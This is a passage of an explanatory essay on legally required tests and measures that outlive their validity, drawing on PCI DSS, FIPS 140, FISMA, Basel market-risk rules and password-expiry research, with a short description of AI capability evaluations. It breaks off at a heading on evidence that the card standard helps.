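# Required methods that outlived their validity: cybersecurity compliance, bank capital rules and AI capability evaluations

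## How rules come to require a particular test or measure

A required method is a test, measure or procedure that a law, contract, standard or supervisor obliges a firm to use, or rewards it for using. Regulators use required methods when they want to limit a harm they cannot observe directly. A bank supervisor cannot see next month's trading losses, and a government office buying an encryption device cannot know whether an attacker will break it, so each relies on the result of a prescribed calculation or test. Such rules govern payment card security, the computer systems of US federal agencies, cryptographic products and bank capital. Lawmakers have recently begun to write them for artificial intelligence.

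How well such a rule works depends on the method's validity, or how closely its result tracks the risk it is used to judge. A frozen method is one that the law still requires after its validity has declined. The older regimes provide decades of evidence about how this happens. The tests required for AI are new, and the models change quickly.

### The proxy problem

Regulators can measure some harms directly. A monitor on a factory chimney, for example, can record emissions all day. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a 2002 workshop in Washington, D.C., where officials from a dozen US agencies and academic researchers discussed rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to meet it. Several participants thought such rules much easier to run for chimneys than for fires, tanker spills or reactor accidents, because for rare events someone has to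 predict the outcome. Reactor meltdowns, for instance, happen too rarely for a regulator to rank operators by how many they have had.

When regulators can't measure a harm directly, the usual reason is that it is rare. In other cases, only the firm may have the relevant facts, or the harm may not be detectable until long after the decision that caused it.

The regulator therefore picks a proxy, something it can measure now and believes is correlated with the harm. In an aviation example from Coglianese and colleagues, the aim is to prevent injuries in crashes, but a rule can instead require enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly. Engine power is easy to test. The rule depends on an assumed link between climbing quickly and not crashing, and the regulator needs to know how strong that link is to set the threshold. Regulators often don't know this well, even in well-studied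 fields such as air pollution, where the link is between emissions and human health.

Vehicle rules have relied on very specific proxies. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes the laboratory test behind US emissions limits for heavy diesel engines in the 1990s. Technicians ran the engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the emissions. That average stood in for everything the engine would emit on the road. Early US air bag rules relied on crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. According to Cary Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), air bags that passed created additional risk for children and smaller adults, and the government later adopted a more sophisticated test. The dummy test had reasonable validity for average-sized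 men but little for these passengers, so a claim that a test is valid needs to specify what it tests and for whom.

A performance standard, which sets an outcome rather than a method, works only if the agency can specify, measure and monitor performance, as Coglianese points out. If performance has to be predicted, someone has to approve the firm's method of predicting it. A nuclear safety rule, for example, can set an overall level of safety and still require the operator to follow a prescribed modelling procedure, which restores much of the rigidity that the performance standard was supposed to remove. For rare harms, then, rules tend to end up requiring a method even when regulators set out to avoid one. The evidence for this comes more from practitioners' experience than from measurement. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other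 kinds of rule and found none.

### Four older regimes and one new one

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private set of security requirements for organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. The major card companies issued the first version in 2004. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard. The standard binds merchants and payment processors mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks.

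The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) required US federal agencies to protect their information and computer systems. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce, to write the security standards and guidelines that agencies follow for all systems except national security systems. Congress replaced the act in 2014 with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, also called FISMA.

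FIPS 140, a Federal Information Processing Standard that NIST first issued in 1994, sets security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles the keys. Under the standard, US federal agencies may protect sensitive information only with modules that have been validated, meaning officially confirmed to have passed the required tests. NIST and the Canadian government announced the joint validation programme in July 1995, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025).

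The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors set up in 1975 by the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries, issued its market risk rules in January 1996. The rules require banks to hold capital against losses from movements in market prices. A bank may calculate the amount from its own estimate of value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. The Committee cannot itself bind a bank, so national authorities put its rules into force. Three US agencies did so with a joint rule in September 1996, which one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced to the banks it supervises (OCC, 1996).

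An AI evaluation generally scores a system on a specified task with a specified set of data. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which in practice is measured by the number of correct answers to a set of test questions. A capability evaluation here means a test of what a model can do that helps someone judge whether it could cause serious harm. For instance, evaluators build a computer system with a deliberate security hole, hide a short piece of text behind it, give the model a command line and record whether it retrieves the text. They treat success on many such exercises as evidence that the model could help with a real intrusion. Capability evaluations have no single founding date, and companies, academics, non-profit groups and government bodies all write them. They began as a voluntary practice, but the EU's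 AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models.

### What a fixed method offers

One reason to fix a measure in a rule, even an indirect proxy, is comparability. Two banks with identical holdings can report different value-at-risk if one uses data from a calm period and the other from a turbulent one. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explicitly gives consistency of capital requirements across banks as a reason for restricting how banks build their models. The Committee's own tests suggested that requiring a minimum length of past data would reduce such differences. AI evaluations have a similar appeal. As Abdu and Jacobs explain, evaluators apply one generic procedure to many systems, which makes the systems directly comparable on whichever dimension the procedure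 measures.

A fixed method also lets firms know whether they are complying with the law. Coglianese and colleagues contrast two ways to regulate vegetation beside a railway line. A rule can require that vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or it can require that vegetation stay at least three feet from the track. The first version is closer to the rule's purpose, but the second lets a railway company know whether it has complied before the inspector arrives. Workshop participants reported that regulators disliked exercising so much discretion under vague standards, and that firms disliked being subject to it. Small firms in particular may prefer clear instructions to the expense of working out their own solution.

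Rules also come to require a particular test because sharing one reduces the work of checking. Before the FIPS 140 programme, each government office assessed encryption products for itself, with no standard requirements. Every office needed some expertise, and vendors had to support every office's assessment. The programme replaced these separate assessments with one shared test, and a buyer can now look up a product's certificate. The test documents now supply the expertise that each office once needed. The international standard behind FIPS 140-3 breaks each requirement into assertions that must be true of the product, lists the evidence the vendor must supply for each one, and sets out how the tester must check it. A laboratory can follow these instructions without having to decide for itself what makes a cryptographic module secure.

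All of these benefits depend on keeping the method the same. If the test changes, this year's results are no longer comparable with last year's, firms have to work out again what compliance means, and inspectors have to learn a new procedure. So even without inertia or lobbying, a regulator has good reasons to leave a method alone.

### Four routes to legal force

A method can acquire legal force in at least four ways, which differ in who has the power to change it later.

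The most direct way to require a method is to write it into the rule. The 1996 Basel text specifies how often a bank must compute value-at-risk, at what probability, over what holding period and from how much past data, and how to turn the result into a capital charge. It let a bank choose, under its supervisor's guidance, between this approach and a standardised calculation. The US agencies gave banks less choice. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) summarises their rule as requiring any institution with significant exposure to market risk to use its own internal value-at-risk model, within the rule's parameters. Changing a method written into a rule means amending the rule. The Basel Committee reserved the right to modify its specifications as it gained experience, but each national authority would then have to amend its own rule as well.

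A rule can instead cite a standard that someone else has written. FIPS 140-3 takes its security requirements from one international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test methods from another, ISO/IEC 24759. NIST in turn tells federal agencies that their cryptographic modules must meet FIPS 140 to comply with FISMA. US policy encourages citing outside standards. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, traces this policy to a 1995 act of Congress that directed federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, in which industry and other experts agree on common specifications.

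The effect of citing an outside standard depends on whether the rule names a particular edition or the current version. FIPS 140-3 cites particular editions of international standards, from 2012 and 2017, so a revision by the international committee does not by itself change the US requirement. NIST can adjust the details by issuing its own supplementary publications. In 2009, Nevada instead passed a law requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so the private council that maintains the standard can change what the law requires without a vote in the legislature.

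Other rules name no method and instead require the "state of the art". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take the state of the art into account when they choose how to secure personal data, and the AI Act has similar wording for evaluations of the most capable models. This duty becomes stricter as practice improves, but firms still have to decide what to do, so regulators, trade associations and standards bodies publish more specific guidance or codes of practice. Coglianese and colleagues observe that such codes sometimes become, in effect, the prescriptive standards that flexible rules were meant to replace. They cite 1982 work by the political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who had already seen officials and firms treat non-binding government guidelines as binding. Firms have an incentive to follow the guidance because they can point to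 it in a dispute, while a firm that departs from it has to prove that its own method is at least as good.

The last route is a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects a firm from liability if it does certain things. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Choi notes that NIST's publications are the first three on the statute's list. Businesses in Ohio have no general obligation to adopt them, but a cautious company lawyer will probably recommend it.

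A large buyer can have the same effect. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were unencrypted, so a vendor that wants federal customers needs a certificate even though FIPS 140 does not bind vendors. The scholars Nadiya Kostyuk and Susan Landau, whose work Choi discusses, argue that this government demand gives NIST's cryptographic standards a ready market and leads to their adoption worldwide. PCI DSS mostly works this way too, because a shop that wants to take cards has to accept the card networks' terms. The same method can therefore be legally required for one group and commercially necessary for another, so repealing the law would not necessarily end its use.

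### Who checks, and who pays

Under self-assessment, a firm runs the required test or fills in the questionnaire using its own staff. Many smaller merchants show compliance with PCI DSS this way. Banks calculate their own value-at-risk, and AI developers run many of the capability evaluations of their own models. In cryptography, official terms distinguish self-assessment from independent testing. A vendor may call its product FIPS 140-3 "compliant" when it only believes that the product meets the requirements. NIST explains that "validated" means an independent laboratory has tested the product and the government programme has verified the testing.

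Those laboratories are accredited private assessors. A public accreditation body checks their competence, but the vendor hires them and pays their fees, which vary by laboratory. The equivalent under PCI DSS is the Qualified Security Assessor, a private company that the PCI council approves and the merchant or payment processor pays.

Government reviewers come in later and often examine a report instead of the product. In the FIPS 140 programme, officials from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. Public budgets and submission fees each pay for part of this work. Under FISMA, each agency's inspector general, an internal but independent watchdog, evaluates the agency's security programme every year or hires an outside auditor to do it, at taxpayers' expense.

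A supervisor has a continuing relationship with the firm and wider powers over it. The 1996 Basel rules allow supervisors to make a bank run its model on a test portfolio and provide any other information they need to check the model. The rules also include a backtest, which compares the model's past predictions with what then happened, and a poor result can raise the bank's capital charge. In the United States, the industry pays for much of its supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges banks assessments and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation collects deposit insurance premiums, while the Federal Reserve is funded largely by income from its own securities.

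In most of these arrangements, the assessed firm thus pays at least part of the cost, and the more important difference is probably whether it can choose its assessor. A vendor dissatisfied with one laboratory can take its next product to another, while a bank has much less choice of supervisor.

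## When a required method counts as frozen

A method counts as frozen only if a rule still requires it well after published evidence has shown that it doesn't track the risk or that an available alternative works better. Many required tests are expensive or unpopular but don't meet this definition.

"Well after" has no exact threshold. Regulators need time to check new evidence and consult on a new rule, and firms need time to change their systems. NIST's most recent revision of its password rules took two years and seven months from first draft to final text. That is a rough guide to how long an ordinary revision takes, and a much longer delay needs some other explanation.

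Saying that a required method is frozen is separate from saying that it crowds out better work by taking money, staff or attention. A useless test that takes ten minutes a year may be frozen without displacing anything. Crowding out can also happen with a valid test, if it is so expensive that it leaves no money for more important work. Evidence of crowding out has to show what people would have done without the requirement.

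### Four reasons a required method can be bad

Some methods never worked. For example, a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man could not measure how safe an air bag was for a child, however well the test was run.

Other methods worked at first but became outdated. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, in 1977. By 1998, computers had become so much faster that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was able to build a machine that found a DES key in under three days by trying one key after another.

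People can also learn to game a method by passing the test without reducing the risk. Finally, someone may subvert a method by building a weakness into it, which is the usual explanation for the weakness in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

The remedy depends on why a method is invalid. A fixed review date can catch a method that has become outdated, but a method that never worked needed a trial before it became compulsory. Regulators can make gaming harder by varying the test, but to address subversion they need to examine who designed the test. A method can be invalid for more than one reason, and critics of value-at-risk in bank capital rules have argued that several apply to it.

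### Periodic password changes

For decades, security rules required people to change their passwords on a schedule. An early federal example was *Password Usage* (1985), which the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) wrote for all federal agencies that used passwords. It set a maximum password lifetime of one year, and security officers were to choose the shortest practical lifetime within that limit. The main purpose of changing passwords was to shut out an intruder who had secretly learned one. An appendix explains that a change removes this risk if the new password is "totally independent of the old password". Users were to choose passwords at random "if possible", but the appendix called for systems to check only that the new password was not identical to a recent one.

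Limiting a password's lifetime limits how long an attacker can keep guessing it. The security blogger lukenotricks (2009) described how a later NIST guide used this idea. A password with 30 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^30 (about a billion) possibilities. If an attacker is limited to 2^16 guesses (65,536) while the password is in use, the chance of success is at most 2^16/2^30, or about 1 in 16,000. That limit allows about 180 guesses a day for a year, or 730 a day for 90 days. A stricter daily limit on login attempts can therefore give the same protection as changing the password more often.

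Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether new passwords were independent of old ones. They obtained 51,141 password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users choose a new password every three months. They cracked enough hashes to study 7,752 accounts.

For each account, the researchers gave a program one old password and had it search for a later one. The program made small edits, such as replacing a 1 with a 2 or moving a symbol from the front to the back. The most successful version used a list of 534 edits and applied up to three in a row. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which edits to try first, then tested that order on the remaining fifth.

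The program found the later password in 41% of accounts, and each success took under three seconds on average. This was an offline attack, in which the attacker can test unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file. Online attacks are harder because many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords. With a shorter list of 50 edits, the program found 17% of the later passwords, and its successful searches took just over four guesses on average. With a limit of five guesses, it got into 13% of accounts.

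Choosing stronger passwords didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues divided the accounts into fifths by estimated password strength. The program succeeded against 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth, 22% in the next, and 40% to 44% in each of the three strongest. The researchers suggested that people who had worked hard on one good password might be unwilling to invent another.

The sample probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it left out accounts whose passwords the researchers couldn't crack. But even if every excluded account had resisted the attack, the offline success rate would still have been about 31%. Changing passwords did stop this particular attack in most accounts. The researchers had no comparable system without expiry, so they couldn't test whether forced changes led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. They concluded that it "may be appropriate"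 to abandon expiry, perhaps in exchange for requiring much stronger passwords.

Official practice changed slowly. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, still made its staff change passwords every 60 days. According to Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says*, the agency's technologist, Lorrie Cranor, challenged the policy, and the chief information officer asked her for research. The 2010 study was the most relevant evidence she had.

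NIST reversed its advice in June 2017. Its new guidelines said that organisations "should not" require periodic password changes, but must force a change if there was evidence that the password was compromised. NIST explained that users often make predictable alterations, such as increasing a number, which create a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues had measured this behaviour. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed "should not", which NIST uses to discourage a practice, to "shall not", which prohibits it for anyone who wants to conform. The first draft of this revision came out in December 2022.

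For part of this period, NIST's password guidelines conflicted with its separate catalogue of security controls for federal systems. CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication* reproduces the fourth revision of the catalogue's password control, from 2013, which required agencies to set and enforce minimum and maximum password lifetimes. NIST removed the requirement in the next revision, in September 2020, more than three years after its guidelines had advised against expiry.

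PCI DSS took longer. Until version 4.0, it required password changes at least every 90 days. SANS, a security training organisation, advised firms that wanted to drop expiry to document their reasons and use compensating controls, meaning other safeguards that an assessor might accept instead. Under version 4.0, published in March 2022, a firm that relies on a password as the only proof of identity must either have users change it every 90 days or continuously analyse the security of accounts and adjust access automatically. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, keeps this choice. Firms that also require a second proof, such as a code from a phone, don't have to do either.

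The lags below run from October 2010, when Zhang and colleagues presented their study.

| Rule change | Date | Time since the study |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines advise against periodic changes | June 2017 | 6 years 8 months |
| NIST control catalogue drops password lifetimes | September 2020 | 9 years 11 months |
| PCI DSS offers an alternative to 90-day changes | March 2022 | 11 years 5 months |
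| NIST guidelines prohibit periodic changes | July 2025 | 14 years 9 months |

The lag could be counted from 1999, but 2010 is the fairer starting date. In 1999 Anne Adams and Angela Sasse reported that half of their 139 questionnaire respondents used related passwords, but their survey didn't show how easily an attacker could exploit the similarities. Counting from their report would make the lag before NIST's 2017 reversal more than 17 years.

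The 90-day rule in PCI DSS was therefore frozen until at least 2022. Its current status is less clear because the standard no longer requires the practice, which NIST prohibits, but still accepts it.

The best-documented reason password expiry failed is that users gamed it, although most were probably just trying to remember their passwords. They could satisfy the rule by changing one digit, which did little to stop an intruder. The rule may also have become outdated. Schneier (2017), in *Changes in Password Best Practices*, called expiry "an old idea for an old way we used computers", and Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016), in *Revisiting Password Rules*, similarly traced password rules to past security concerns. It is harder to say whether expiry ever worked well, because nobody measured its effect on a large scale before 2010.

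The evidence for crowding out is much weaker. EDUCAUSE's *Time for Password Expiration to Die* (2017) argues that 90-day changes impose needless cost on organisations. That is plausible, but it would take further evidence to show that they would otherwise have spent the money or time on better security.

### SSL and early TLS: an admitted flaw and a later deadline

A regulator may accept evidence that a method is flawed and still leave it in use. Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and its successor, Transport Layer Security (TLS), encrypt data sent between computers, such as card details sent to a shop's website. In October 2014 Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that let someone who controlled the network connection recover small pieces of encrypted data, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

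The PCI council responded within about six months, announcing in April 2015 that SSL and early versions of TLS no longer counted as strong cryptography. Firms could not use them in new systems and had until 30 June 2016 to remove them from existing ones. But in December 2015 the council moved the deadline to 30 June 2018. Its general manager, Stephen Orfey, said that the migration was technically simple but that merchants, payment processors and banks had run into business problems. Some card terminals could keep using the old protocols after 2018 if their operators could show that the terminals were not vulnerable to known attacks.

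This is a borderline case. PCI DSS never specifically required SSL, but it accepted SSL as a way to meet its encryption requirement. The final deadline came three years and eight months after POODLE, so existing systems could comply for a long time while using encryption that the council considered inadequate. The council had a reason to delay, since a shop that switches off an old protocol too early may lose customers whose devices can't use the new one. Unlike with password expiry, every firm knew from 2015 that the method was being phased out.

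### AES: an old method that still works

NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001 after a public competition to replace DES. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use an approved cipher, and for most purposes that now means AES. The requirement is almost 25 years old, but AES doesn't count as frozen, because cryptographers have found no practical way to break it.

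Researchers have tried to break AES. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on the full version with a 128-bit key. It needs about 2^126 operations, about a quarter of the 2^128 needed to try every key, but still roughly 10^21 times the work of trying every DES key. A regulator that replaced AES because of its age would impose large costs on agencies and their suppliers for little or no gain in security. If someone published a practical attack, the delay in replacing AES would be measured from that publication, not from 2001, when AES became a standard.

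### How certification systems fail

Even a sound test can produce a misleading certificate. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compares certification of payment equipment with the recommendations of the Ware Report, a 1970 US defence report. The Ware Report recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a system should test it. The National Security Agency later did this work for the government. Under both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do the testing.

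This gives vendors a reason to look for a lenient laboratory. Governments can withdraw a laboratory's licence for poor work, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where one had done so. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

Their clearest example of gaming is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card's PIN. It was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, which was supposed to show that it resisted devices for recording PINs. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs, and hide the recording device in a compartment at the back. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but nobody had sent the result to a government body for certification. The British banking association that ran the scheme called such products "evaluated" instead of "certified".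 The researchers couldn't get a copy of the certification report or find out which laboratory had done the work.

The IBM 4758, a device that stores banks' cryptographic keys, failed for a different reason. Its hardware earned the highest FIPS 140 rating, but the evaluation didn't cover the IBM software that controlled how banks could use the keys. The software was supposed to stop anyone from exporting a strong 112-bit key under the protection of a weak 56-bit one. An attacker could get around this by having the device generate two weak keys and finding each by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The software then let the attacker join them into one 112-bit key, export the bank's other keys under it and decrypt them. The hardware test may have been excellent, but the certificate was never valid evidence that the whole system was secure.

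Murdoch and colleagues also describe methods that age. Certificates for PIN terminals expire, but usually only after the manufacturer has stopped selling the product. They recommend new testing whenever criminals become more capable, in addition to any fixed expiry date. Their account thus covers methods that never worked, methods that aged and methods that were open to gaming, but not standards that were deliberately weakened. When they write of participants who "subvert" certification, they mean people who avoid part of the process, as in the case of the PIN terminal.

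## Checkbox compliance in the payment card standard

Critics of PCI DSS often complain of checkbox compliance, in which firms meet the listed requirements whether or not doing so reduces risk. The phrase covers two failures that the organisation scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy-practice decoupling, a firm adopts a rule but doesn't follow it, as when a shop certifies that it encrypts card numbers but stores them as plain text. In means-ends decoupling, the firm follows the rule but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose, as with 90-day password changes.

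Stricter inspection can reduce the first failure, but reducing the second requires changing the rule. PCI DSS is vulnerable to both because it combines a list of security measures with a separate system for checking that firms have taken them.

### How a firm shows that it complies

PCI DSS groups its rules under 12 broad requirements, from network security to staff policies. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), counted 851 controls in version 3.2, published in 2016. A merchant must prove its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments.

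*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes three kinds of evidence of compliance. Merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Every quarter, a scanning company uses automated tools to probe their internet-facing systems from outside. The largest merchants also need an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, who inspects computer settings and interviews staff. Card networks generally require this audit for merchants with more than six million transactions a year, and sometimes for those with more than one million. Most merchants are far smaller, so their banks rely on the questionnaire and the scans.

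Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check a merchant's answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version of the questionnaire for merchants. They also found no direct legal penalty for false answers, although a card network may fine a merchant if its non-compliance leads to a breach.

Merchants choose and pay their scanning companies, and some look for lenient ones. In *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), Jeremiah Grossman, whose firm WhiteHat Security was an approved scanning vendor, said that some customers disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. His firm sent them to a competitor it thought would pass them more easily. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, objected that assessors could also sell the products that fixed the flaws they found. Bob Russo, then the PCI council's general manager, replied that the rules did not require merchants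 to buy from the company that had scanned them.

### Heartland and Target

In 2008 thieves stole the records of about 130 million cards from Heartland Payment Systems, a US payment processor. According to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), the theft began around June. Trustwave, the dominant PCI assessor, had found Heartland compliant in April. Trustwave also passed the retailer Target in September 2013, weeks before thieves put malware on its network and stole about 40 million card numbers.

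Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, gave two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) reported that after the breach he insisted Heartland had implemented every control in the standard. That would make the breach a case of means-ends decoupling. In 2014 he told the Star Tribune that Trustwave's report had contained "glaring errors" and had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. If so, nobody had properly checked whether Heartland was following the standard. He added that he didn't think even a correct assessment would have prevented the theft.

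A former Trustwave assessor blamed the company's bonuses. He said that someone on a salary of $100,000 could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by completing as many assessments as possible, and that he had been doing about one a week. Trustwave declined to comment. Most of the assessors' contracts also limited their liability for bad work.

These cases don't show how often assessments fail. The newspaper identified at least seven Trustwave clients, including Heartland and Target, that had breaches after passing. But Trustwave had carried out thousands of assessments, most of them followed by no known problem, and such a large assessor would probably have had some clients breached even if its work had been excellent. Outsiders can't easily compare it with its competitors, because Visa and Mastercard keep secret which assessor checked which merchant.

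### The claim that no compliant firm has had a breach

Defenders of PCI DSS have argued that firms like these were not really compliant. In 2007 a spokesman for the PCI council told Vaas that no organisation compliant with the standard had ever suffered a breach. He was discussing CardSystems, a payment processor that had exposed the data of 40 million cardholders by June 2005. CardSystems said that it had passed an independent audit in December 2003 and received Visa's approval in June 2004. The spokesman's argument, with its last step made explicit, was as follows:

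1. The standard prohibits firms from storing the data on a card's magnetic stripe.
2. CardSystems admitted that it had stored this data.
3. CardSystems was therefore not compliant when the breach happened, whatever an auditor had concluded earlier.
4. If it had complied, the thieves would have found no such data to steal.
5. Every other firm that had a breach was also non-compliant.

The first four steps are reasonable. The rule is specific, and an inspector could have found the violation before anyone knew about the theft. But the last step needs evidence from all the other breaches, which the council was not collecting. Russo said he knew of no breach at a compliant merchant in the previous four or five years, but he also said the council didn't get involved in forensics.

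Verizon, which investigates card breaches, had more evidence. In its 2015 report on PCI compliance, it said that none of the companies its forensic team had investigated over ten years had been fully compliant when breached. The weight of this finding depends on how many firms are compliant at any given time. Verizon also found that only about 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. If 29% of all firms were compliant and compliance had no effect on breaches, the chance that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant would be 0.71^10, or about 3%. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a decade of such findings. Either compliance protects firms, or investigators judge firms more strictly after a breach than assessors do before one.

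Investigators are probably stricter than ordinary assessors, because they know how the thieves got in and need to find only one lapse among hundreds of controls. Target passed its assessment in September, but said in government filings that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant because companies that suffer breaches almost always get that verdict. If investigators treat the breach itself as proof of a lapse, the claim becomes true by definition and no breach could count against it. In a fair test, assessors would apply the same procedure to firms with and without breaches, without knowing which were which. Verizon's comparison between forensic investigations and ordinary assessments doesn't do this.

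Even if the claim is true, it doesn't make the certificate reliable. A bank can see that a merchant has passed, but not whether it still complies two months later. Defending the security measures this way means conceding that the checking system failed. By 2014 the council was claiming less, and its spokesman Mark Meissner said "Compliance does not equal security" in response to the Target breach.

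### What the scanners missed

Breaches reveal bad certificates only when thieves happen to attack the firms that hold them. Rahaman and colleagues tested the checking system more directly by building an online shop, BuggyCart, with 35 flaws they could switch on or off, and trying to get it certified. Six of the flaws concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers in a database, which a remote scan can't detect. A scan could in principle detect the other 29, and a merchant had to fix 26 of those to pass.

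The researchers used six commercial scanning services, two of them on free trials. The PCI council had approved four of the six. For each service, they began with every flaw on the site switched on, fixed only what the service required, and ordered another scan. When the site passed, they counted the remaining flaws. All six certified the site while it still had serious flaws. Two of the approved companies used the same scanning system, so the table combines their results.

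| Listed price | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (shared system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

None of the services detected that the shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two login pages that were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Such flaws are hard to find from outside. The researchers also tried four general-purpose web scanners, and only one found either of the vulnerable login pages.

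In other cases the scanner found the flaw and passed the site anyway. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. Under the council's guidelines a site should fail for this, but only two services made the researchers fix it. According to the paper, five of the six services broke the guidelines by certifying a site despite flaws they had detected.

In May 2019 the researchers also ran 17 simple checks on 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented them from passing. One flaw accounts for much of this figure, since 760 of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, but they couldn't confirm this.

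Their results are strong evidence of policy-practice decoupling, both in shops that don't follow the standard and in scanning companies that don't follow the council's guidelines. The council told the researchers that it routinely warned scanning companies or removed them from its list after customer feedback. It also said it kept changing its test sites for approving scanners so that companies couldn't learn to game them.

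### What the standard missed

Stevens and colleagues looked for means-ends decoupling by asking what could still go wrong at a firm that followed every rule exactly. Their team of six read three US standards line by line and found 148 problems: 46 in PCI DSS, 81 in the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax data, and 21 in a security standard for the electric grid.

PCI DSS protected only the part of a firm's network that held card data, so an intruder could get into a neglected part next to it and work inwards. The standard also set no deadline for fixing flaws found in a penetration test, a simulated attack on the firm's systems. An assessor told the researchers that firms often put off these repairs, then assigned one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. If a firm used automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, the standard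 required assessors to carry out extra checks. A firm worried about failing those checks could avoid them by not installing the monitoring, although the researchers considered this a low risk.

About half of the problems in the tax rules were in a section that the Internal Revenue Service had copied from an old version of NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST had since updated the catalogue twice, but the copy still contained outdated requirements, including password expiry.

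Four outside experts assessed 49 of the 148 problems, giving priority to the most serious. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, judged 10 plausible in other organisations and rejected three. Only one expert, whose organisation belonged to the PCI council, assessed the PCI DSS problems, confirming 18 of 20 and calling the other two plausible. The expert on the electric grid confirmed only one of nine, partly because other standards in the same family covered some of the gaps. Reading one standard in isolation may therefore exaggerate its weaknesses. The study also relied on expert judgement about what could go wrong, and didn't measure how many breaches these problems had caused.

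The researchers then had trouble finding anyone to tell. None of the three standards was open for public comment, and none had a clear channel for reporting security problems between comment periods. The US government's computer emergency team and MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the main public list of software flaws, said they dealt with flaws in software, not in standards. Nine attempts to contact the Internal Revenue Service over three months produced only automated replies. The researchers had more success with PCI DSS because a member of the council passed on their findings. They learned that the group drafting version 4 had already adopted their recommendation to extend the standard's protections to the whole network.

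Retailers criticised the standard on more basic grounds at a House of Representatives hearing in March 2009. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation testified that the card industry should stop requiring merchants to store card data at all, according to Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*. He argued that protecting the data in a few secure places would be easier than expecting millions of merchants to guard it. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, suggested that the card companies had written the standard to shift blame onto retailers, CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported. Both sides had money at stake, since retailers were paying for compliance and a redesign could have moved some of that cost to the card companies.

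### Evidence that the standard helps

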